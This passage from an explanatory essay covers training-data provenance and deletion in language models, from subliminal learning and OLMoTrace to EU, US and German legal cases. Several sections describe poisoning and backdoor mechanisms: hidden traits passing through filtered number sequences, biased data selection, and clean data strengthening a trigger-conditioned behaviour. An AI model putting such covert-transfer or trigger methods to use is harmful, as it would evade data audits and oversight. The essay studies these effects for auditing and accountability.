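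A model may not make such deductions unaided. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned four models on separate invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of those facts. The models did well when they wrote out their reasoning and no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. This limitation offers little protection, because a user can let the model write out its reasoning, or can ask for h and d separately and draw the conclusion themselves. Compositional provenance assumes that every step of a derivation passes through the software that keeps the labels, but here the user may do the last step outside that software.

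### Facts scattered across thousands of records

Someone could list the witnesses in the family example, but in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained models on facts that no small group of records contains. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with code names such as "City 50337". No example identified any of the five places, and each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place it was paired with. When asked which city a code name stood for, ten models gave the right answer (Paris, for instance) 56% of the time on average.

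To measure lucky guessing, the researchers checked how often the models gave the same answer when asked about a different code name. The models gave that answer consistently more often for the correct code name. The researchers also put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of a model without this training, and it essentially failed. The models therefore probably worked out the locations during training, rather than by recalling examples when asked.

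Three exact distances usually fix a point on a globe. If any three examples were enough for the model, the 5,045 examples about one place would contain about 21 billion minimal witnesses, and an operator would have to delete 5,043 examples to break them all. The model surely needed more than three, because the researchers added noise to the distances. But removing any one example would make almost no difference, so someone relying on leave-one-out scores would conclude that the knowledge had no source.

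In another task, each training example contained a single coin flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues could nevertheless tell which coin a model had trained on from the probability it gave to the answer "0.8". This worked for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

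The concept of a witness applies only when a set of records is either sufficient or not, but each coin flip shifts the model's estimate only slightly. Databases track totals by pairing numbers with provenance tokens. This would work here if the software kept a count of heads, but training leaves no such count for the operator to correct.

Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially for complicated patterns, even though they built their datasets to encourage it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave both models, so current models may be better still. This kind of inference could also be one reason Sindlinger and colleagues' models still knew many facts after nearly every sentence stating them was removed.

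The effect of a record can depend on records about other subjects. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a study of how models use facts from earlier training to explain later data, cites experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable. If the staff newsletter had often been right about other matters, deleting those items might reduce how much a model learns from it about Dana Reyes.

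### Traits passed through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. **Generate.** Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
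2. **Filter.** Discard any reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. **Train.** Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about cats.
4. **Ask.** Ask the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Students often name the teacher's animal, and the effect extends to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's unrelated output raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. These experiments tested preferences and skills, so they don't show that a particular fact, such as Reyes's employer, would pass to a student in the same way.

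Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than training all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions the correction can use. In their tests, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

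*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the best step size for each rank, and the peak at the middle ranks disappeared. With 25,800 sequences, a student with a rank-1 correction named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student named them 3% of the time. Penalising large changes to the weights also strengthened transfer, as did adding more sequences. With enough data, even full fine-tuning passed on the preference. Identical data can therefore produce very different results, so a record of the data without the training settings isn't enough to predict what the student will acquire.

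Nief and colleagues' finding about context has held up better. A student model trained to prefer wolves named them 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) used in training. With an empty system prompt, it named them 12.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the original model. An auditor could easily test a student with the wrong prompt and conclude that it had learned nothing from its teacher.

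### Whether the models must share an origin

A simplified version of Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and a small change Δ then gives the teacher its trait. On any text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the slope of each output with respect to each weight. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

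Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. The step moves the student in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it, whatever the text is about. If the models started from different weights, the same change could mean something quite different in each, and the argument fails.

Some experiments support this condition. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) concluded that none of the three animal preferences it tested transferred between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained by an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (August 2026) argued that shared starting weights are required because unrelated models do not share the same internal links between traits and numbers.

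More extensive tests have since shown that the condition is too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied the starting weights, the training data and the design of small models separately. Their control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The gains below are in percentage points of probability for the teacher's animal, and cover only students that beat every control:

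| Teacher and student | Share that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

All of these shares were well above chance. Transfer can therefore happen between models with no common origin, though it is usually much weaker. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate transfer in practice.

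The condition matters even less when the student learns from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word. In that setting, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But part of the signal came from animal words, because the teacher gave them higher probabilities even where the text contained none.

### Influence without authorship

An operator could use a record of authorship to identify the number sequences, even though a content filter can't detect the trait in them. If each line has a token for the teacher's hidden instruction, setting that token to zero removes every line the teacher wrote under that instruction. The operator would have to discard all of these lines, since nothing shows which ones mattered most.

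Even a record of who wrote the training data can miss the source. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the biased teacher's sequences. They then had an unbiased model write new sequences and replaced the numbers in them with random ones drawn at those frequencies. Although the biased teacher wrote none of the new sequences, they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models. To catch this, a log would need to list the frequency table as an input.

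A teacher can also influence a student through data selection alone. Feng and colleagues tested a method that takes pairs of existing answers, one chosen and one rejected. It scores each pair by how much a hidden instruction would strengthen the teacher's preference for the chosen answer, then trains the student on the highest-scoring pairs. The student can acquire the hidden preference from text that the teacher did not write. In provenance polynomials, selection adds no token for the source of the selection condition, so the labels would include tokens for the original writers but not for the teacher.

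### Tracing a model's descent

Feng and colleagues note that language models now write, filter and grade training data for other models. An auditor may therefore need a list of a model's ancestors as well as its documents. Such lists can be wrong even when nobody has a reason to mislead. Tang and colleagues found that a set of published research models were supposed to start from different random weights but did not. They had to train two replacements before they could test whether starting weights mattered.

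An auditor with the weights of two models can check whether one was fine-tuned from the other with LoRA. A rank-r LoRA correction is a product of two thin matrices, so subtracting the parent's weight matrix from the child's leaves a matrix of rank r or less. Two independently trained models would almost never differ so simply. The pattern would disappear if the developer later trained all the weights, and the check doesn't show whether one model was trained only on text the other generated.

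Tang and colleagues' results suggest that subliminal transfer would be an unreliable test for teachers and shared ancestors, even though it is usually strongest when teacher and student are built on the same model. When students learned from full probabilities, a teacher built on a different model passed on more of the preference than one built on the student's own model in 13 of the 30 pairs. Early versions of a Pythia model transferred little through numbers even to copies of themselves, so a negative result would not rule out a common origin.

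Inspecting the student may reveal what it acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the trait without the training data, by comparing the LoRA correction with directions that represent words in the original model. But the same trait could have come from any of many teachers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so even a correct reading of the student could point to the wrong teacher.

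### Clean data that strengthens other data

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding harmless data to a training set can strengthen the effect of harmful data rather than dilute it. In a harmless version of their experiment, the examples standing in for harmful data came from a model instructed to answer in German. These examples contained no German, but their prompts all included a particular name. A student model trained only on these examples never answered in German. After the researchers added clean examples of the same task without the name, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, and never on the control questions.

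Training for just as long on the marked examples alone had no effect, so extra training was not the cause. Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier and in a model that behaved badly only under a particular prompt.

They explain it with a regression model. In the marked examples, the task and the mark always occur together, so these examples don't determine which of them goes with the trait. Suppose a model predicts the trait by adding 3u if the task is present and v if the mark is present, and training finds the solution with the smallest u² + v². The marked examples require 3u + v = 1, which gives u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. A question on another subject that contains the mark scores only 0.1. Clean examples add the requirement 3u = 0, so v has to be 1 and the same question scores 1.

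A provenance polynomial could represent the need for both datasets as a product. But a developer who tested each dataset alone would find nothing wrong with either. In a database, the label on a saved result stays correct whatever tables someone joins to it later. A safety test or influence score for training data has no such guarantee, because other data can change what a model learns from the same examples. Deleting data can also change the effect of the data that remains. If the owner of the clean examples withdrew them, the student might stop responding to the mark, even though the marked examples had not changed.

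### One observation, many reports

AI systems can also make one piece of evidence look like several. An assistant summarises a report, a colleague quotes the summary in an email, and the assistant later finds the email and treats it as confirmation. Suppose a valve is equally likely to be open or closed, and a source that is right 75% of the time reports that it is open. The odds that it is open become 3 to 1, or 75%. If the assistant then counts two copies of the report as independent sources with the same reliability, it multiplies the odds by 3 twice more and reaches 27 to 1, or 96%, with no new evidence.

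Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, propose training models to avoid this. They treat each distinct observation as an evidence root. A report inherits the roots of the reports it draws on and may add new ones. The correct probability depends on the union of all the roots, so each root counts once however many reports repeat it. This is like dropping the exponents from a provenance polynomial, which turns e³ into e.

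Their training method shows a model groups of matched cases. It penalises the model for changing its answer when a report only repeats old evidence, and for failing to change it by the right amount when a report adds new evidence. The comparison models trained on the same underlying cases, but without these penalties. The table gives errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

| Model and training | Change after eight repeats (should be 0) | Error when new evidence arrives |
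|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-4B, new method | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Phi-4-mini, ordinary | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Phi-4-mini, new method | 0.12 | 0.41 |

A change of 1.01 raises 75% to 89%, while a change of 0.09 raises it to about 77%. A model could pass the repeated-report test by ignoring everything, so the researchers also compared pairs of reports with the same author and finding, where one report declared a new measurement and the other a copy. The new method more than halved the error in how differently the models treated the two.

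Some of the benefit may come from seeing more material, because the new method used 13 versions of each case and ordinary training used seven. The questions were also artificial, with yes-or-no answers and stated records of each source's reliability. The new method reduced drift in a simulation where more copies of a model's claims returned as the model became more confident, but the people passing on those claims were simulated.

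Someone must supply the links between reports, and the method assumes that they are correct. Without the links, it treats three copies of one mistake as three independent confirmations. In the Reyes case, the conference programme and the newspaper article might both have copied her employer from the newsletter. If r stands for the newsletter's original information, the label on the fact is r(n + p + a), not n + p + a. Deleting the newsletter file sets n to zero and leaves the fact in place. If the newsletter was wrong, the operator should set r to zero, which removes all three documents' support for the fact.

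## Provenance and deletion in deployed systems and legal cases

Before anyone can withdraw the newsletter's information from a model, someone has to know whether the newsletter was in the training data. For most widely used models, only the developer can find out. But the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes all the training data for its OLMo language models, so anyone can search it.

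### Matching answers to a whole training corpus

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that finds the parts of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For the largest model it covered, with 32 billion weights, that meant searching 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion text tokens. The tool works in five steps:

1. **Match.** Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end inside a word.
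2. **Filter.** For each stretch, multiply together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Keep the stretches with the lowest results, which are usually long or contain rare words. The number kept is 5% of the answer's length in tokens, or 23 stretches for an average answer of 458 tokens.
3. **Retrieve.** Fetch up to ten passages that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
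4. **Merge.** Join overlapping stretches, and combine passages that come from the same document.
5. **Rank.** Order the documents with BM25, the keyword search, using the question and answer together as the query.

Ai2 sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that begins there, like a dictionary, because reading 4.6 trillion tokens for every answer would take far too long. Suppose an answer contains "works for Harlow Mills", which would fall between the entries "works for Harlow Foods" and "works for himself". No entry can match more of the phrase's opening than the better of these two neighbours, so the longest match is "works for Harlow". The software needs only one lookup for each starting position in the answer, and it can run the lookups in parallel. In a test on 98 conversations, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average, on a server with 40 terabytes of fast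 storage and no graphics processors.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it. In one of their examples, an OLMo model solved a competition problem, and the tool found one of the model's calculations, which gives 210, in the training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have done the calculation with a skill it learned from thousands of other examples. In the second case, training without the line would have changed nothing. The tool can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't use the model's weights.

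Exact matching also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which the researchers renamed identifiers, such as variable names, in code snippets and then searched for the originals. A search scores 100% when the true source ranks first and 50% when it ranks second. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method, HST, on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed identifier, but scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than HST on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

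The display wouldn't work as a deletion list either, since it leaves out most of the answer and shows at most ten passages for each stretch. But the index behind it can count and retrieve every exact match, so a developer could search it directly for "Dana Reyes". The data doesn't have to be published, since, as Liu and colleagues point out, any company with the full training data for its own models could offer such tracing.

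### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of how the company built its dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) lists categories of training data: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors, data from users who had opted in, and text that Anthropic generated. Reyes could learn from such a list that the newspaper article might be in the training data, but not whether it was.

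Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. Under the European Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. A national newspaper could probably find its website in such a list, but a small local paper might not, and neither could look up a particular article.

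The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit AI datasets, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues report that popular hosting sites omitted the licences for over 70% of datasets, and that over 50% of the licences they did list were wrong. The group's 2024 audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech & Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use.

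A dataset that combines several sources should carry the strictest of their terms, just as a query result requires the highest security clearance of any record it combines. Many of these datasets evidently did not carry the strictest terms of their sources.

The group also studied how website owners withdraw consent. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets, including C4, a large collection of web text. Within about a year, owners had put at least 5% of C4's text off limits to web crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. They did this through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages not to collect. Blocking future collection doesn't remove the copies that developers already have, or their effect on existing models.

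### Rules that reach the model

Regulators have begun to apply deletion and privacy rules to models as well as files, with different levels of detail:

| Rule | What it requires | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Publishing the main datasets and web domains | Dataset and source |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settlements | Deleting specified data and the models developed from it | Dataset |
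| European Data Protection Board, Opinion 28/2024 | Showing that people's data are very unlikely to come out of a model before calling it anonymous | Whole model, tested for individuals' data |
| California privacy law, as amended in 2024 | Treating information that an AI system can output about a person as personal information | Person |

None of these rules requires a company to trace an answer to individual training records, as record-level tracking tools try to do.

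The FTC's settlements depend only on a link between a dataset and a model, which a company can usually establish from its own files. The Everalbum order covered models that the company had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric data, so nobody had to measure how much any photograph had contributed. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted similar terms in 2022 over children's data. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid did so in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops. It also had to tell outside companies to delete the images and anything they had developed from them.

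Destroying a model removes the data's effect, along with everything else the model learned. That may be acceptable for a face-recognition system built from improperly obtained photographs. It would be far more drastic for a general-purpose language model trained on one unlawful dataset among thousands, and these three settlements don't show whether the FTC would require it in such a case.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, rejected the view that a trained language model is always anonymous. A developer who claims anonymity must show that the chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, whether by extracting it from the weights or by querying the model. The developer must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully,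 a national authority may order it to erase the part of the dataset that was processed unlawfully. Where that isn't possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate.

California's amendment, AB 1008, took effect in January 2025. It states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. This extends the state's existing privacy rights to those systems, but the amendment doesn't explain how a developer should delete something from a model or prove the deletion. The law also excludes publicly available information, so it probably wouldn't help Reyes with the newspaper article.

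### Whether the weights contain the data

A right to have data deleted from a model is of little use if, legally, the model never contained the data. Authorities have given opposite answers:

| Authority | Material | In the weights? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg data protection authority, July 2024 | Personal data | No | Discussion paper |
| English High Court, *Getty v Stability AI*, November 2025 | Photographs | No | Appeal due for hearing in November 2026 |
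| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v OpenAI*, November 2025 | Nine song lyrics | Yes | Appeal pending |
| Munich Regional Court, *GEMA v Suno*, July 2026 | Six musical compositions | Yes | First-instance ruling |

The Hamburg authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the mathematical relationships between them. On this view, the right to erasure applies to an AI system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself, and using a model can be lawful even if its developer broke the law in training it. The description of training is broadly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for text that a model has memorised. A compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, but people still regard it as a copy if software can recover the text.

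GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI in a Munich court over lyrics by well-known German authors. GEMA showed that simple prompts made OpenAI's models produce identical or nearly identical lyrics, and the court concluded that the models contained the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It dismissed a claim over the false attribution of altered lyrics, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains.

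Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court treated selected screenshots as enough to prove storage and then drew much broader conclusions about training. The second objection is stronger. A model is very unlikely to produce a long, exact text by chance, so even a few successful prompts are good evidence that it memorised that text, provided that neither the prompt nor a web search supplied the words. But nine famous songs are a poor sample of what a model memorises, since famous lyrics appear in many places online. OpenAI's appeal is expected to focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*.

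The English case concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that its weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The parties had not contested the same point as in Munich, although the passage reads like a direct rejection of the Munich position. Getty Images, the photo agency that brought the case, had dropped its main copyright claim because Stability AI trained the model outside the UK. It then argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" under British law without storing the photographs. Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI Getty granted permission to appeal* notes that Getty did not claim the model contained copies.

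The ruling is therefore weak evidence about what image models memorise. A key question on appeal is whether something must store a copy of a work to be an infringing copy of it. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that the judge allowed the appeal to go ahead partly because this point is "both novel and important". According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was to put its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026.

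The Munich court has since extended its position to music. In its ruling against Suno, whose model generates songs, it again treated memorisation in the model as reproduction. Conventus Law reports that the court also applied US copyright law to training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence. The court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

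Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts in the United States, where more than a hundred lawsuits are pending, will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this test unsatisfying as policy. Under it, a model could contain one song and not another, and a song's status could change when someone discovers a better prompt. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in such lawsuits, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

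Extraction is also a different test from the retraining standard. If a model improved at mathematics by training on someone's worked solutions but couldn't reproduce them, a court that looks only for copies would find nothing to delete.

### When nobody can show what the model trained on

A publisher that can't extract its text from a model has to prove in some other way that the developer used it. This problem arose in *Like Company v Google*, the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claimed that Google had used its articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions.

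Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the court declare the questions about training inadmissible, partly because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles. He added that EU law generally permits training under its exception for text and data mining, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). If Gemini's training data had been as open as OLMo's, the publisher could have searched it to establish whether Google had trained on the articles.

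Retrieval left better evidence, but it was still weak. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the example at the centre of the case, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. None of this was in the article, and a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Szpunar presumed that Gemini had used Like Company's articles to answer users, but thought this summary probably did not infringe the publisher's rights.

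In Szpunar's view, getting round a chatbot-blocking paywall may be infringement, and so may reproducing an article's way of telling the story so closely that readers no longer need the original, but repeating the facts isn't. If the court agrees, the local paper might be able to stop a chatbot from imitating its article about Reyes, but not from using the article to say where she works. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had only begun deliberating when he delivered it.

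### Filters in place of deletion

No company appears to have shown publicly that it removed one person's data from the weights of a deployed model. The best-documented cases involve controls on what the system displays. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer" and "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal. The technology journalist Benj Edwards reported in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) that the names caused no such problem when developers used OpenAI's models directly.

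That difference strongly suggests a filter, a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks it when it finds a match. A filter does not change the model's weights, so the model may still produce the information through another route, or when a user describes the person without giving the name. If the operator used such a filter for Reyes, the assistant would also refuse to discuss other people named Dana Reyes who had made no request.

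The privacy group noyb has documented two complaints about false information ChatGPT gave about people. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024) describes a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about the person. *AI hallucinations: ChatGPT created a fake child murderer* (2025) concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing two of his children. ChatGPT stopped making the accusation after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people. Presumably no training document contained the accusation, so there was no record to delete, and noyb argued that the false information might remain in the model. Web search changed the answers users see, but those answers don't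 show what the weights would produce without it.

Courts may nevertheless encourage filters. Szpunar proposes holding chatbot providers responsible for infringing answers if they haven't taken credible and effective measures to prevent them, or if such copying is inherent in their business model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the Munich court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a model, but required them to prevent further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, internal guidelines, licences, or retraining for future versions.

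A filter would deal with only part of that ruling, because the court also treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies. The court's order covers storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. Under that wording, OpenAI might be able to comply with the storage part by running the models on servers in another country, without changing their weights.
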